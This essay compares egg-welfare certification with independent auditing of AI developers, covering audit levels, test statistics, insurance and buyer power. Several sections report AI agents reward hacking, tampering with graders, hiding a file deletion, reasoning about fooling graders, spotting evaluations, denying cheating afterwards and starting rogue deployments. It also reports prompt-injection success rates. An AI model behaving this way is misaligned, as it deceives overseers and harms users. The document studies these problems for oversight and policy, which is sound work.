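Certifiers typically visit a farm about once a year and look at its records as well as its barns. A flock of 100,000 hens lays roughly 80,000 eggs a day, so a farm that claimed to sell 120,000 cage-free eggs a day from that flock would have to be getting some elsewhere.

Someone also has to trace the eggs after they leave the farm. In EU shops, each egg has a stamped code that starts with a digit for the farming method: 0 for organic, 1 for free-range, 2 for barn and 3 for cages. The rest of the code identifies the country and the farm. American cartons with the US Department of Agriculture's grade mark show the packing plant's number and the packing date, so tracing an egg to a particular barn depends on the plant's own records.

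A determined supplier can still cheat. In 2010 an English court jailed the egg dealer Keith Owen for three years for fraud. Between 2004 and 2006 he had sold tens of millions of eggs as free-range or organic, though many came from caged hens. Shoppers could hardly have noticed, since eggs are a credence good, meaning that buyers can't tell how they were produced even after eating them. Inspectors can sometimes detect this kind of fraud with ultraviolet light, which reveals the faint lines a cage's wire floor leaves on a fresh shell.

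Even so, campaigners had asked for something unusually easy to check. An inspector can easily see whether a barn has cages. Taking them out is expensive, so a farmer who has done it is unlikely to put them back before the next visit. (The hybrid systems that some American producers installed are an exception, because they can switch back.) An inspector can therefore learn a good deal about the rest of the year from a single visit, but much less about ammonia in the air or injuries among the hens, which can change from week to week.

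### What customers can't see in an AI system

An AI developer's customers normally see only the model's outputs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that at the end of 2025, even most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users.

Customers can't see how the developer trained the model or on what data, because developers keep much of this confidential. They sometimes have good reasons, but these details can matter a great deal for safety. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A customer who tested one of these models on ordinary tasks might never find out that it had cheated in training.

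Other behaviour is hard to observe because the situations that prompt it are rare. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives case studies of leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data while acting as agents in high-stakes scenarios. A customer could use the same models for a year without running into a comparable situation.

An agent may also behave differently when it works with others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and when the shared record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 percent copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the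 others. Testing one agent therefore doesn't show a buyer how a few hundred will behave together.

An AI system can also change after it has been checked. A developer can replace the model, or change the instructions, filters and tools around it, which can matter just as much. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Egg inspectors don't face the same difficulty because farmers can't rebuild their barns overnight without telling anyone.

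Customers know least about the models that a developer uses only internally. For example, they could not have tested the prerelease OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. An egg inspector can count the barns, but an AI auditor may examine a well-controlled flagship product and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company, a problem that Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness.

### Why a low failure rate takes so many tests

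Testing a model is the obvious alternative to looking inside it. Suppose a bank wants to know how often an AI agent will leak account details, and each test run has the same unknown probability p of a leak. The chance that n independent runs all come out clean is

(1 − p)^n

If a given value of p would make a clean record less than 5 percent likely, the bank can rule that value out with 95% confidence. The limit is where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

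p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a hundred test runs without a leak show only that the leak rate is probably below 3 percent, and a thousand show that it is probably below 0.3 percent. To show that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 runs in total if one leak occurs. Even 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because a bank whose agents handled a million requests a day could still have 100 leaks a day.

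The calculation also assumes that the bank notices every failure. Large tests usually rely on another AI model to read the results, as the British government's AI Security Institute describes doing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute treats its figures on cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. If the bank's monitor caught only 80 percent of leaks, it would need 37,500 clean runs instead of 30,000.

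For a large bank, writing enough realistic test situations is probably much harder than getting the computing time to run them. Running one prompt 30,000 times reveals very little about how the agent handles other prompts, so the runs have to resemble what it will meet in use, including rare cases that nobody has thought of. Attackers make this harder because they search for requests the agent handles badly instead of picking requests at random.

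The result applies only to the version the bank tested. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, lists five new models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. A customer that moved to each new model as it came out would have to repeat the test every time or assume that the new model was at least as safe as the old one.

### When a model recognises the test

A farmer who expects an inspector can sweep the floor, but he can't remove his cages in a morning. An AI model may be able to change the behaviour that a buyer is checking. If it recognises a test and behaves better than usual, 30,000 test runs without a failure reveal little about how it behaves the rest of the time.

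Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked whether each one came from a test. Given one of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be one about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing. The experiment measured whether models could spot a test when asked, not whether spotting one changed their behaviour. Models have improved a great deal since then.

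There is some evidence that models do take the test into account. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) says that modern agents often cheat and explicitly reason about how to fool the grader. (MIRI is a research institute that has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic.) *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research digest, describes a finding that OpenAI's o3 model increasingly considered what its grader would reward as training went on.

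Models also mistake real situations for tests. The same digest reports that Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations because they took the targets for simulations. A buyer therefore has to worry that a model's belief that it is in a test could make it behave well during an evaluation or badly in the real world.

Testers can make their tests more realistic, and auditors with access to a model's internals may be able to look for signs that it is performing below its ability. Both are harder for an ordinary customer than for the developer.

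### What Gray Swan's tracker measured

Outsiders can still measure some things, and the differences between models can be very large. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, is a public record of how AI models do on 17 safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task.

According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. In one example, an agent that has to free up space in shared storage deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using and finishes without reporting the deletion. An agent can also cheat by tampering with the program that scores its work or crossing a forbidden boundary. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers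 can't train on them, even by accident.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
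| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A buyer can safely conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more often than GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks like these. The developer's name isn't enough to predict how often a model cheats, since the rates for Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, so a contract should specify the version.

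Small differences in scores mean much less. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, and its upper end almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. If a contract limited cheating to fewer than 5 percent of runs, this test could not show whether Opus 5.5 complied.

The sample is also far too small to establish that cheating is rare. Twenty-five scenarios with five repeats each make 125 runs, or somewhat more if some scenarios have several variants. By the rule of three, a model that never cheated in 125 runs could still cheat up to 2.4 percent of the time. The uncertainty is even larger because repeats of the same scenario aren't fully independent. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 240 times as many runs.

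A good score on a cheating test doesn't guarantee a good score on other tests. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. On that test, attackers who had 15 attempts got through to Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time.

Other measurements of cheating give quite different numbers. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that every model the British institute tested had sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. The rate was 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. When questioned afterwards, models often didn't admit it.

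The widest gap is on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The US standards agency, NIST, found cheating in 0.3 percent of the records it examined, and cautioned that its figures show only what its review tool detected. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study of 22 models for the security company Dreadnode, reports cheating in 37.1 percent of successful attempts. NIST's figure is a share of all records, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Models in the Dreadnode study passed 41.5 percent of the time on average but only 26.1 percent without cheating, so about 15 percent of all attempts were cheated passes, which is still about 50 times NIST's figure. NIST and Kouremetis examined different models, and perhaps looked for cheating with different degrees of care.

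The cheating rate also fell, from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, when Kouremetis told models not to cheat, listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But instructions of this kind raised the rate for four models. A buyer's own prompts can therefore move the rate far from a published score, and sometimes raise it.

Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests and controls the results, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Gray Swan would then be like the activist in Feddersen and Gilligan's model. But buyers would have to read the scores and act on them, and the tracker was only a few days old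 in early December.

### What an auditor would see

Outside tests can't reveal much about training, internal models or a developer's security. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors get confidential access to all three and publish their conclusions. The auditors would check the developer's claims and compare its practices with its policies, the law and industry standards. They would examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions about safety.

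The proposal has four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditors have to take on trust.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Practices that differ from the documents; undisclosed models |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | Problems in anything they didn't sample; hidden training runs |
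| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data, and internal messages about safety and security | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus hardware inspections and unannounced visits by several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

A level 1 audit might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditors would repeat some of the developer's own tests and confirm that customers were getting the model they had examined. They could expect to discover most deliberate concealment only at level 3 or above.

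In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that level 1 was already achievable and that level 2 would be by the middle of the year. With large investments, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers of leading models, and level 2 soon for the most advanced.

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while the highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a developer with billions in revenue, and would be small for its customers if they shared the bill. If 100 companies split a $600,000 audit, each would pay $6,000, probably less than one of them would spend on a serious test of its own.

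Brundage and colleagues expect some customer demand for audits. An audit would save each buyer from evaluating the model on its own, and a developer that passed could use the result to win sales from governments and regulated industries. They describe pressure from customers, investors and insurers as a stopgap until formal requirements exist. Without audits, they argue, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one and spend less.

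They don't think customers will be enough, though. Some developers sell little to businesses or, like Safe Superintelligence, have no products on sale, and others may gain in the short term by cutting corners. They want governments to require audits when buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, but point out that not every developer sells to governments either.

Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that would probably gain from more auditing, such as METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. However, the paper also warns that audits could turn into box-ticking and that developers could shop around for a lenient auditor.

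### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much it matters who picks and pays the auditor. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The factory chose and paid the auditor, as the audited company does for SOC 2 reports and Microsoft's supplier assessments. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than it cost to take the pollution readings, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

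Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the arrangement for some factories. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

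- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
- A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant complying with a pollution limit. Many of these false readings fell just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report compliance falsely, a drop of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. The dishonesty therefore came mostly from the old system, not from a few bad auditors.

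The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues think owners realised the regulator would now get reliable reports. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear.

The researchers introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy in the second year helped by itself. If random assignment caused most of the improvement, an AI buyer that only paid for repeat checks would see much less of it.

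The team also roughly doubled government inspections at some plants, from two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), their report for the study's funder, found in a preliminary analysis that the regulator cited these plants for more violations, but that the extra inspections alone did not significantly reduce pollution. The researchers suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

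Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. Two differences matter for AI. A pollution auditor measures a known substance against a legal limit, while AI auditors don't yet have agreed limits for most dangerous capabilities. The Gujarat regulator could close a factory or have its water and electricity cut off. A group of AI customers could copy the central fund and the random assignment fairly easily, but the developer would have to agree to let the auditor in.

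### Independent audits of AI developers by late 2026

Before 2026, government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers fixed. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first level 1 audits. Outside reviewers also examined OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish.

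The broadest examination was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information on how the company used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected the risk to increase within months.

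No customer could have discovered this from a product. But the companies kept a good deal of control over the process. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling the public, and they could remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR could publish the overall report without their approval, which it called an improvement on earlier arrangements. It was unusually open about depending on good relations with the companies and about sometimes leaving out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. According to its website, these companies have also given it access to models and tokens (the units in which developers measure use), which it uses for evaluations and research.

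This conflict of interest is milder than the one in Gujarat, where auditors sold reports for less than the measurements cost. But an assessor still has a reason to soften its criticism if the company can turn it away next time.

After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done and why. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI confirmed its part in the attack. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Anthropic was planning a similar METR review of incidents in which its models hacked outside systems, according to the commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*.

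All of these were voluntary, and there is no public sign that a customer's contract required any of them. Customers may also find the results hard to use when choosing a supplier. METR tried not to invite safety comparisons between the four companies in its report, so a bank can learn from it that the industry has a problem but not which developer handles it best.

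## Bargaining power and motive in the egg and AI markets

An outside auditor can examine a developer's training records and internal models only if the developer allows it. Customers could make an audit a condition of buying, but they have to care enough to insist, and the developer has to need their business enough to agree.

### Which side needs the other more

A few dozen companies produce most American eggs. WATTAgNet's *Top egg company trends statistics and predictions* identified 67 producers that held 337.9 million hens at the end of 2018, roughly the entire national table-egg flock at the time. Food and Power, a website about concentration in the food industry, attributes 87 percent of production to 59 companies and 28 percent of sales to the four largest. The largest, Cal-Maine Foods, had 44.5 million hens in 2024, according to Petfood Industry's *Top 25 US egg producers in 2024*.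 That is about 14 percent of the 309 million table-egg hens reported in USDA's *December Egg Production Up Slightly* (2026).

Even Cal-Maine depends heavily on a few buyers. Walmart, including Sam's Club, accounted for about 33.6 percent of its sales in the 2025 financial year, and its three largest customers for about half, according to Medici List, an unofficial summary of the company's figures. Cal-Maine's sales totaled $4.26 billion, of which Walmart accounted for about $1.4 billion. If Walmart had set a firm deadline for buying only cage-free eggs, Cal-Maine would have had to convert more barns or find new customers for a third of its sales. A lack of bargaining power therefore seems unlikely to explain Walmart's slow progress.

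AI developers depend much less on any one customer than egg producers do. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its planned stock market listing in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of the year, about 80 percent of it from enterprise customers that pay by usage. Nearly 2,000 customers pay $1 million or more a year, and 250 pay at least $10 million, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). At the first half's rate, a customer spending $10 million a year provides about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue, roughly a thousandth of Walmart's share of Cal-Maine's sales.

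A handful of customers matter much more. Anthropic's five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In 2025, two unnamed customers provided 12 percent each, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese report based on Reuters' account of a draft prospectus. Two customers therefore provided almost as large a share in 2025 as five did in 2026, which suggests that Anthropic is becoming less dependent on its biggest buyers.

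Some investors guess that the two customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which sell AI tools for programmers, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), but nobody has confirmed this. Both tools also offer models from Anthropic's competitors. If the guess is right, these customers could move a lot of business elsewhere without rebuilding their products, which would make them the closest equivalent among Anthropic's customers to Walmart in the egg market.

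Anthropic's costs give its customers more bargaining power than their individual shares suggest. Many customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of cloud computing and must pay for much of it even if its customers use little. It therefore can't easily afford to lose many customers at once. Kahn reports that Anthropic now offers lower prices to customers that sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. A customer that wants a safety condition should ask for it before signing such a contract, because afterwards it can't credibly threaten to leave.

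Other developers may be harder to influence. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so a boycott by AI customers would hurt it less than it would hurt Anthropic.

### Cloud companies and open-weight models

Cloud companies could hold AI developers to safety standards that individual customers can't enforce. Sales through cloud providers' marketplaces made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). If Amazon listed only models whose developers had passed an outside audit, a developer would have to accept the audit or lose one of its main routes to business customers.

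In that case, Amazon would be acting more like a card network, which can refuse a shop access to its payment system. It wouldn't be acting as a buyer, because Anthropic sets the price, counts the customer's whole payment as its own revenue and pays the marketplace a commission, which Reuters estimated at about 16 cents on the dollar in 2025.

Unlike Visa, which doesn't own a large stake in the shops it polices, Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026. Anthropic has also agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036. If Amazon stopped selling Claude, it would lose commission, put some of that computing revenue at risk and reduce the value of its investment. Google and Microsoft have similar ties to Anthropic, and all three cloud companies also compete with it. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether a safety condition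 from one of them was a sincere precaution or a way to slow down a rival.

Customers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These give a buyer a useful alternative when it wants a lower price or more control over its data. A company that runs the model on its own computers doesn't have to share its prompts with the developer, and the version it has tested stays the same until the company replaces it.

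Open-weight models are much less useful as a threat in safety negotiations. A buyer can't impose conditions on the training of a model that is already on its computers, and the developer can't watch for misuse by people who have downloaded it. In Gray Swan's tests, the open-weight models also cheated far more often than Claude Fable 5.2. A bank would not be very convincing if it threatened to switch to one of them because Anthropic didn't test its models carefully enough.

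### What a developer can change for one customer

A cage-free condition is divisible, meaning that an egg producer can meet it for some customers and not for others. Cal-Maine manages conventional and specialty eggs together "based on the demands of our customers", according to the company text in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. If McDonald's wants cage-free eggs, a producer can convert enough barns to supply it and keep the cages in the others. This made it possible for about half of the American flock to become cage-free while the other half stayed in cages.

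AI developers can also meet some conditions for only the customers that ask. For example, a developer can delete one customer's data sooner than another's, as Anthropic did in the data-retention dispute. But a developer normally trains one model for all its customers, so it can't limit testing for dangerous capabilities to the customers that asked for it.

| Condition | Can the developer apply it to one customer? | Who benefits |
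|---|---|---|
| Delete prompts and outputs sooner | Yes | That customer |
| Block certain uses | Yes, with filters and contract terms | Whoever those uses would harm |
| Supply a specialised version | Sometimes, at extra cost | Mainly that version's users |
| Test for dangerous capabilities during training | No | Anyone the model could harm |
| Protect model weights from theft | Not for a shared model | Anyone a thief could harm |
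| Limit the developer's internal use of new models | No | Anyone those models could harm |

Training a separate model for a single customer would rarely make sense. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, four times the $2.4 billion it spent serving its customers. If its five largest customers provided a quarter of revenue in those six months, together they paid about $4 billion, less than half of the $9.7 billion.

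An indivisible condition is harder to win because the developer weighs its whole cost against the business of the customers that asked for it. Suppose more careful testing would delay each new model and cost a developer $500 million a year. If a customer pays $10 million a year and half of that is profit, the developer would lose $5 million a year in profit if the customer left. A hundred such customers would have to be willing to leave before the testing was worth its cost to the developer. Customers that would rather have new models sooner would oppose the delay.

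If the hundred customers succeeded, however, the testing would protect everyone, including people who had never heard of the developer. Costco's cage-free policy, by contrast, did nothing for the hens that supply Kroger. A single group of AI customers could in principle raise the standard for all of a developer's customers, since the developer would not have a less carefully tested version to sell to the others.

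### Why a customer won't pay for a worthwhile safeguard

Suppose that an AI model might cause a $1 billion accident, and that a safeguard costing $1 million would reduce the chance of it by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth ten times its cost to society:

0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

A customer that would bear $10 million of the loss gains much less:

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

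So the customer will not pay $1 million for the safeguard, although society would be $9 million better off if somebody did. The remaining $990 million of the loss would fall on others.

Customers could split the cost of the safeguard. If twenty companies were in the same position, each would pay $50,000 for a benefit worth $100,000. But each would do better if the other nineteen paid, since the safeguard would protect it either way. Splitting the cost also makes sense only if the customers would together bear at least $100 million of the loss, a tenth of the total, because only then would the safeguard be worth $1 million to them. In the worst accidents their share would probably be smaller, because most of the victims would be third parties and a company can't lose more than it owns.

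The complaints that customers do make fit this reasoning. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies alarmed at their AI spending, and cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40 percent reported cost savings below 10 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that some large customers limit which models their staff may use, and for which tasks, to protect their intellectual property. These companies are willing to accept inconvenience to reduce a risk to themselves.

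Cost alone doesn't explain buyers' lack of interest in safety. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1 percent of these companies' total expenses. If better safeguards raised Anthropic's prices by 5 percent, those expenses would rise by less than 0.005 percent. The companies could easily afford this, much as McDonald's could afford an extra 1.6 cents an egg, but they have no particular reason to pay it.

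Developers also have some reason to tolerate misuse. Between 5 and 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers that used its models in breach of its policies or terms, according to Fried. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation, in which someone queries a model a vast number of times and uses the answers to train another. The same share of first-half revenue would be roughly $0.8 to $1.1 billion. Anthropic has reasons to stop competitors from copying its models, but stricter enforcement still means turning away paying customers.

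### What insurers could change

Liability insurance can turn part of an externality into a business cost. If an accident harms strangers and they can sue, the insurer may have to pay them, so it has a reason to charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. Moreira Tomei and colleagues take cyber insurance as the precedent, because its insurers charge companies with good security less and turn away those with inadequate security.

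In the accident example, an insurer that has sold one customer $50 million of cover would gain

0.01 × $50 million = $500,000

from the safeguard, still less than the $1 million it costs. But suppose the insurer has sold the same cover to ten companies that all use the model, and one accident would lead to claims from all of them. Its exposure is then $500 million and the safeguard is worth $5 million to it. An insurer with many customers on the same model could therefore have a stronger motive than any of those customers to ask how the developer tests it.

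The same exposure can deter insurers from covering AI. Moreira Tomei and colleagues warn that shared models could cause failures across many industries at once, and that insurers struggle to assess systems they can't see into. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude some AI risks from their policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

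An insurance exclusion makes a company bear more of its own losses, so it may choose more carefully what it buys. The exclusion does little for people outside the company, and may leave them worse off if the company can't pay their claims. An insurer could do more by covering only companies whose AI developer had passed an audit, but this condition would reach the developer through its customers and so meet the same difficulties as a flow-down clause. The AI insurance that AIUC sells depends on tests of a vendor's agent, not on how the developer trained the underlying model.

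### Campaigns against AI companies and their customers

Hens can't sue either, and their suffering cost food companies nothing until campaigners threatened the companies' reputations. A campaign could change the accident example in the same way. Suppose a bank thinks that ignoring campaigners carries a one-in-five chance of losing $5 million of profit. Giving in is then worth $1 million to the bank, on top of the $100,000 from avoiding the accident, so it will pay for the safeguard even if it thinks the accident is unlikely.

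Campaigners on AI safety have mostly put pressure on developers directly. In June 2025 the group PauseAI demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing Google of breaking its promises on safety testing. That September, protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, but mainly because of OpenAI's political and government ties. No prominent campaign in these two years seems to have asked banks, retailers or other corporate customers to stop buying from a developer until it tested its models better.

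The egg campaigns suggest that this gap is worth trying to fill, since campaigners made more progress with restaurants and supermarkets than with farmers. Corporate customers can also be sensitive to controversy about their AI supplier, as more than a hundred Anthropic customers showed after the Pentagon's ban.

A public campaign over AI procurement would be harder than the egg campaigns, though. People can picture a hen in a cage, and they know that McDonald's serves eggs. Few of a bank's customers know which model answers their questions, let alone how the developer tested it. The demand would have to be simple enough to fit on a placard and precise enough for the bank to carry out. "Buy only from developers that publish an independent audit" might work, since anyone can check whether a developer has published one. A demand that developers "take safety seriously" would let any bank claim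 that its supplier already does.

### The case for market pressure

Moreira Tomei and colleagues are more hopeful about markets than the accident example suggests. They argue that buyers, insurers, auditors and investors all want to know how risky an AI system is, and that uncertainty about the risk is already reducing sales. To keep sales up, AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover customers' losses. A developer that could prove its systems were safer would win more contracts and raise money on better terms. Its competitors would then have to follow or lose business, even without a regulator to enforce it.

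They give examples from other industries. When insurers raised premiums for commercial property in areas prone to natural disasters, owners installed new roofs and made other improvements to lower their premiums. NASA's strict purchasing rules for the Apollo programme led to more reliable components, which manufacturers later adapted for civilian use.

Better information is essential to their argument. They model a company's dislike of uncertainty as

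λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(s·I)

where I measures how much less the company knows than the developer, λ₀ is its dislike of uncertainty when it knows just as much, and s is how it reacts to its ignorance. If s is positive, ignorance makes the company more cautious. If s is negative, as it may be in a boom, ignorance makes it bolder. Take again the bank that valued an AI system at $8 million after allowing for risk, and suppose that it had full information. With I at 1, the value falls to about $6.7 million if s is 0.5 and rises to about $8.8 million if s is −0.5. The cautious bank may turn down a good system and the bold one may buy a bad one, so both would benefit if developers reported their risks in a standard form.

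The main objection is that all these figures are the bank's own gains and losses. A fully informed bank would know that it would have to pay for only a small part of a $1 billion accident. Moreira Tomei and colleagues don't claim that markets alone can protect society. Their best reply is that private and public risks overlap. An agent that deletes its customer's files may also delete a stranger's, so a developer that trains its model not to delete customers' files will probably make both less likely. This argument is weaker for biological weapons, where the customer may lose nothing.

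An indemnity gives the developer a reason to prevent the losses it has promised to cover, but a customer with a generous indemnity has less reason to ask about the developer's practices. Many indemnities cover copyright claims, which have little to do with dangerous capabilities.

Investors may have too little influence for the argument to hold. Moreira Tomei and colleagues calculate that 1 percent of the money held by hedge funds, private equity, sovereign wealth funds and US pension funds is about $330 billion, compared with the $46 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. They concede that the two sums aren't comparable, and investors would presumably expect a return on the first. New shareholders in Anthropic also won't be able to outvote the founders, because under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company organised by the co-founders will hold 50.1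 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust without a financial stake can elect most of the board. This structure is meant to protect Anthropic's public mission, and may do so, but it leaves outside investors with little power beyond refusing to buy the shares.

Their example of investor pressure is BP, which improved its safety rules and invested in renewable energy after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. That pressure came after the accident had cost BP $65 billion, too late to prevent a first accident. It also didn't last. In February 2025, under pressure from investors to raise profits, BP cut its planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year.

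A last objection is that developers would learn to look safe without being safe. Moreira Tomei and colleagues call this "safety washing" and compare it with investment funds that advertise their environmental virtues but measure them inconsistently. They propose standard measures, including how much computing power a developer devotes to safety work. That figure would be easy to compare, but it measures effort, and a developer could use a great deal of computing power on tests that find nothing.

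### When buyers may not act together

One customer rarely matters to a developer, so buyers would have more bargaining power if many jointly refused to buy, but competition law limits such coordination. A thousand companies are free to decide separately to buy only from audited developers, even if the same campaigner persuaded them all. The legal risk begins when they agree with one another to do so, because section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

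US courts often weigh the harm that a joint refusal to deal does to competition against its benefits. They are most likely to condemn one without a full inquiry when the companies have market power, or control something a competitor needs, and use it to shut that competitor out. Twenty small law firms that jointly insisted on an audit would run a fairly low legal risk but have little effect. Google and Microsoft would have far more effect if they agreed to remove Anthropic's models from their marketplaces, but they would also run a greater legal risk because they would be excluding a competitor.

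A good cause is not a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. AI buyers would have a stronger defence if they argued that a common audit improves competition by helping them compare suppliers.

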